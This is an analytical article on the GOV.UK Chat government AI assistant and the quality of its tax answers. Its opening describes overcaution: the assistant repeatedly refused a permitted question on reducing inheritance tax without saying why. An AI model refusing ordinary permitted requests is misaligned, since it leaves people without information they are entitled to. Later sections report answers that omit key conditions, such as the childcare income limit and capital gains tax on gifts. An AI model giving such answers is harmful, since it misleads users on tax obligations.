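The assistant did less well when the reporter, Ruby Flanagan, asked how to reduce inheritance tax. At first it replied only "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". On the third attempt, Flanagan got a message that the response hadn't met the content guidelines because it might be unclear, misleading or professional advice, with a suggestion to rephrase the question. Flanagan then asked how to reduce the value of an estate for inheritance tax purposes and still got no answer.

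Flanagan could see each time that the chatbot had reached a limit, but not why, and so couldn't tell whether rephrasing was worth trying. GDS says it wants to give people a constructive way forward when it can't fulfil a request, and a link to the inheritance tax guidance would have done that here.

Some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records. The assistant can't arrange this yet, though GDS is working on a way to pass people to the right department within the same chat.

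### The childcare question

As the service launched, The Times reported that Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former lawyer, had said some of its answers on tax were misleading. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) mentions examples about capital gains tax and tax-free childcare, a scheme that helps working parents with childcare costs.

Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) gives a fuller account of the childcare exchange. The question was what would happen to a person's eligibility if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The assistant reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

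The GOV.UK page *Tax-Free Childcare* states that people cannot claim if they or their partner expect an adjusted net income of over £100,000 in the current tax year. Adjusted net income includes salary and savings interest, minus some deductions, such as certain pension contributions.

A £1,000 rise from £99,000 gives exactly £100,000, which is not over the limit. The conclusion was therefore correct for someone who had no other income and met the other conditions, and the reason can be read as literally true. But the same person would lose the entitlement if they also earned £1 of savings interest, and nothing in the reported reply would have led them to check.

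DSIT rejected the criticism, telling National Technology News that the assistant had given appropriate responses to Neidle's questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). That is defensible if the only test is whether the conclusion could be right, but GDS's six evaluation criteria also require a reply to include all the necessary details. For a parent £1,000 below the limit, those surely include the limit.

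Ian Murray, then the minister responsible for digital government, told The Times before the launch that the assistant was "much more accurate than the human context". Bearing & Course Advisory objects that the accuracy score measures only the answer. A helpline adviser can ask about other income, look up the caller's circumstances or pass the call to a specialist. The assistant isn't clearly better than a search engine either. DSIT records that users in the web pilot found it faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only comparable to the site's search, which shows people the pages and leaves them to find the rule.

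### Other tests of its tax answers

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) helps people who can't afford a tax adviser. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports an independent test from May. When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filling in a tax return, the assistant correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and warned that other factors could still require a return.

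When the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, GOV.UK Chat replied that no capital gains tax would be due. But the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. Someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to pay back their winter fuel payment, and the reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." Repayment depends on total income, and the threshold is £35,000, so another £2,001 from savings or rent would change the answer. The reply went on to suggest checking total income, but anyone who stopped after the first sentence would have missed this.

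LITRG found lower accuracy than GDS's 90%, but it asked far fewer questions, all of them about tax. Both findings could be right, because an average across all topics can hide a weaker result on tax, which is among the subjects people ask about most. The average also gives a missing detail about a museum's opening hours the same weight as a missing income limit.

Which? explains that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the correct tax and may also have to pay a penalty. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, is bound by its own incorrect advice only in narrow circumstances, and one condition is that relying on the advice was reasonable. Which? thinks users are unlikely to succeed with that argument because the app repeatedly tells them to check its answers, so the warning protects the government even when users don't check.

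### Details that nobody asks for

The assistant's limits are easiest to see when the software blocks a question, as it does with the World Cup, and hardest to see when an answer leaves out a condition. Which? found an example of such an omission when it asked about tax on rental income. The reply gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the deadline for registering, but didn't mention Making Tax Digital, the new reporting rules that apply from April 2026 to landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. When asked directly about those rules, the assistant explained them in detail, with thresholds and dates.

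The guidance was therefore in the collection, and the assistant could find it, but the landlord had to know that the rules existed before asking. The links may not help, because they lead to the pages the assistant used, and the missing rule may be on another page.

Users also can't see which pages GDS left out of the collection. Most of GOV.UK's 700,000 pages aren't guidance, so their absence may seldom matter. But when the assistant finds nothing, the user can't tell whether GOV.UK has no relevant page or has one that the assistant doesn't search. GDS could offer a link to the ordinary site search with the user's question filled in.

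Missing conditions are harder to fix. When GDS tests a new version, it can measure how many of the necessary facts a reply contains, because its test questions come with ideal answers, but real users' questions don't. The final check could instead search the retrieved passages for income limits, dates and exceptions that the draft omits. For the childcare question, this would work only if the search had retrieved the passage with the £100,000 limit.
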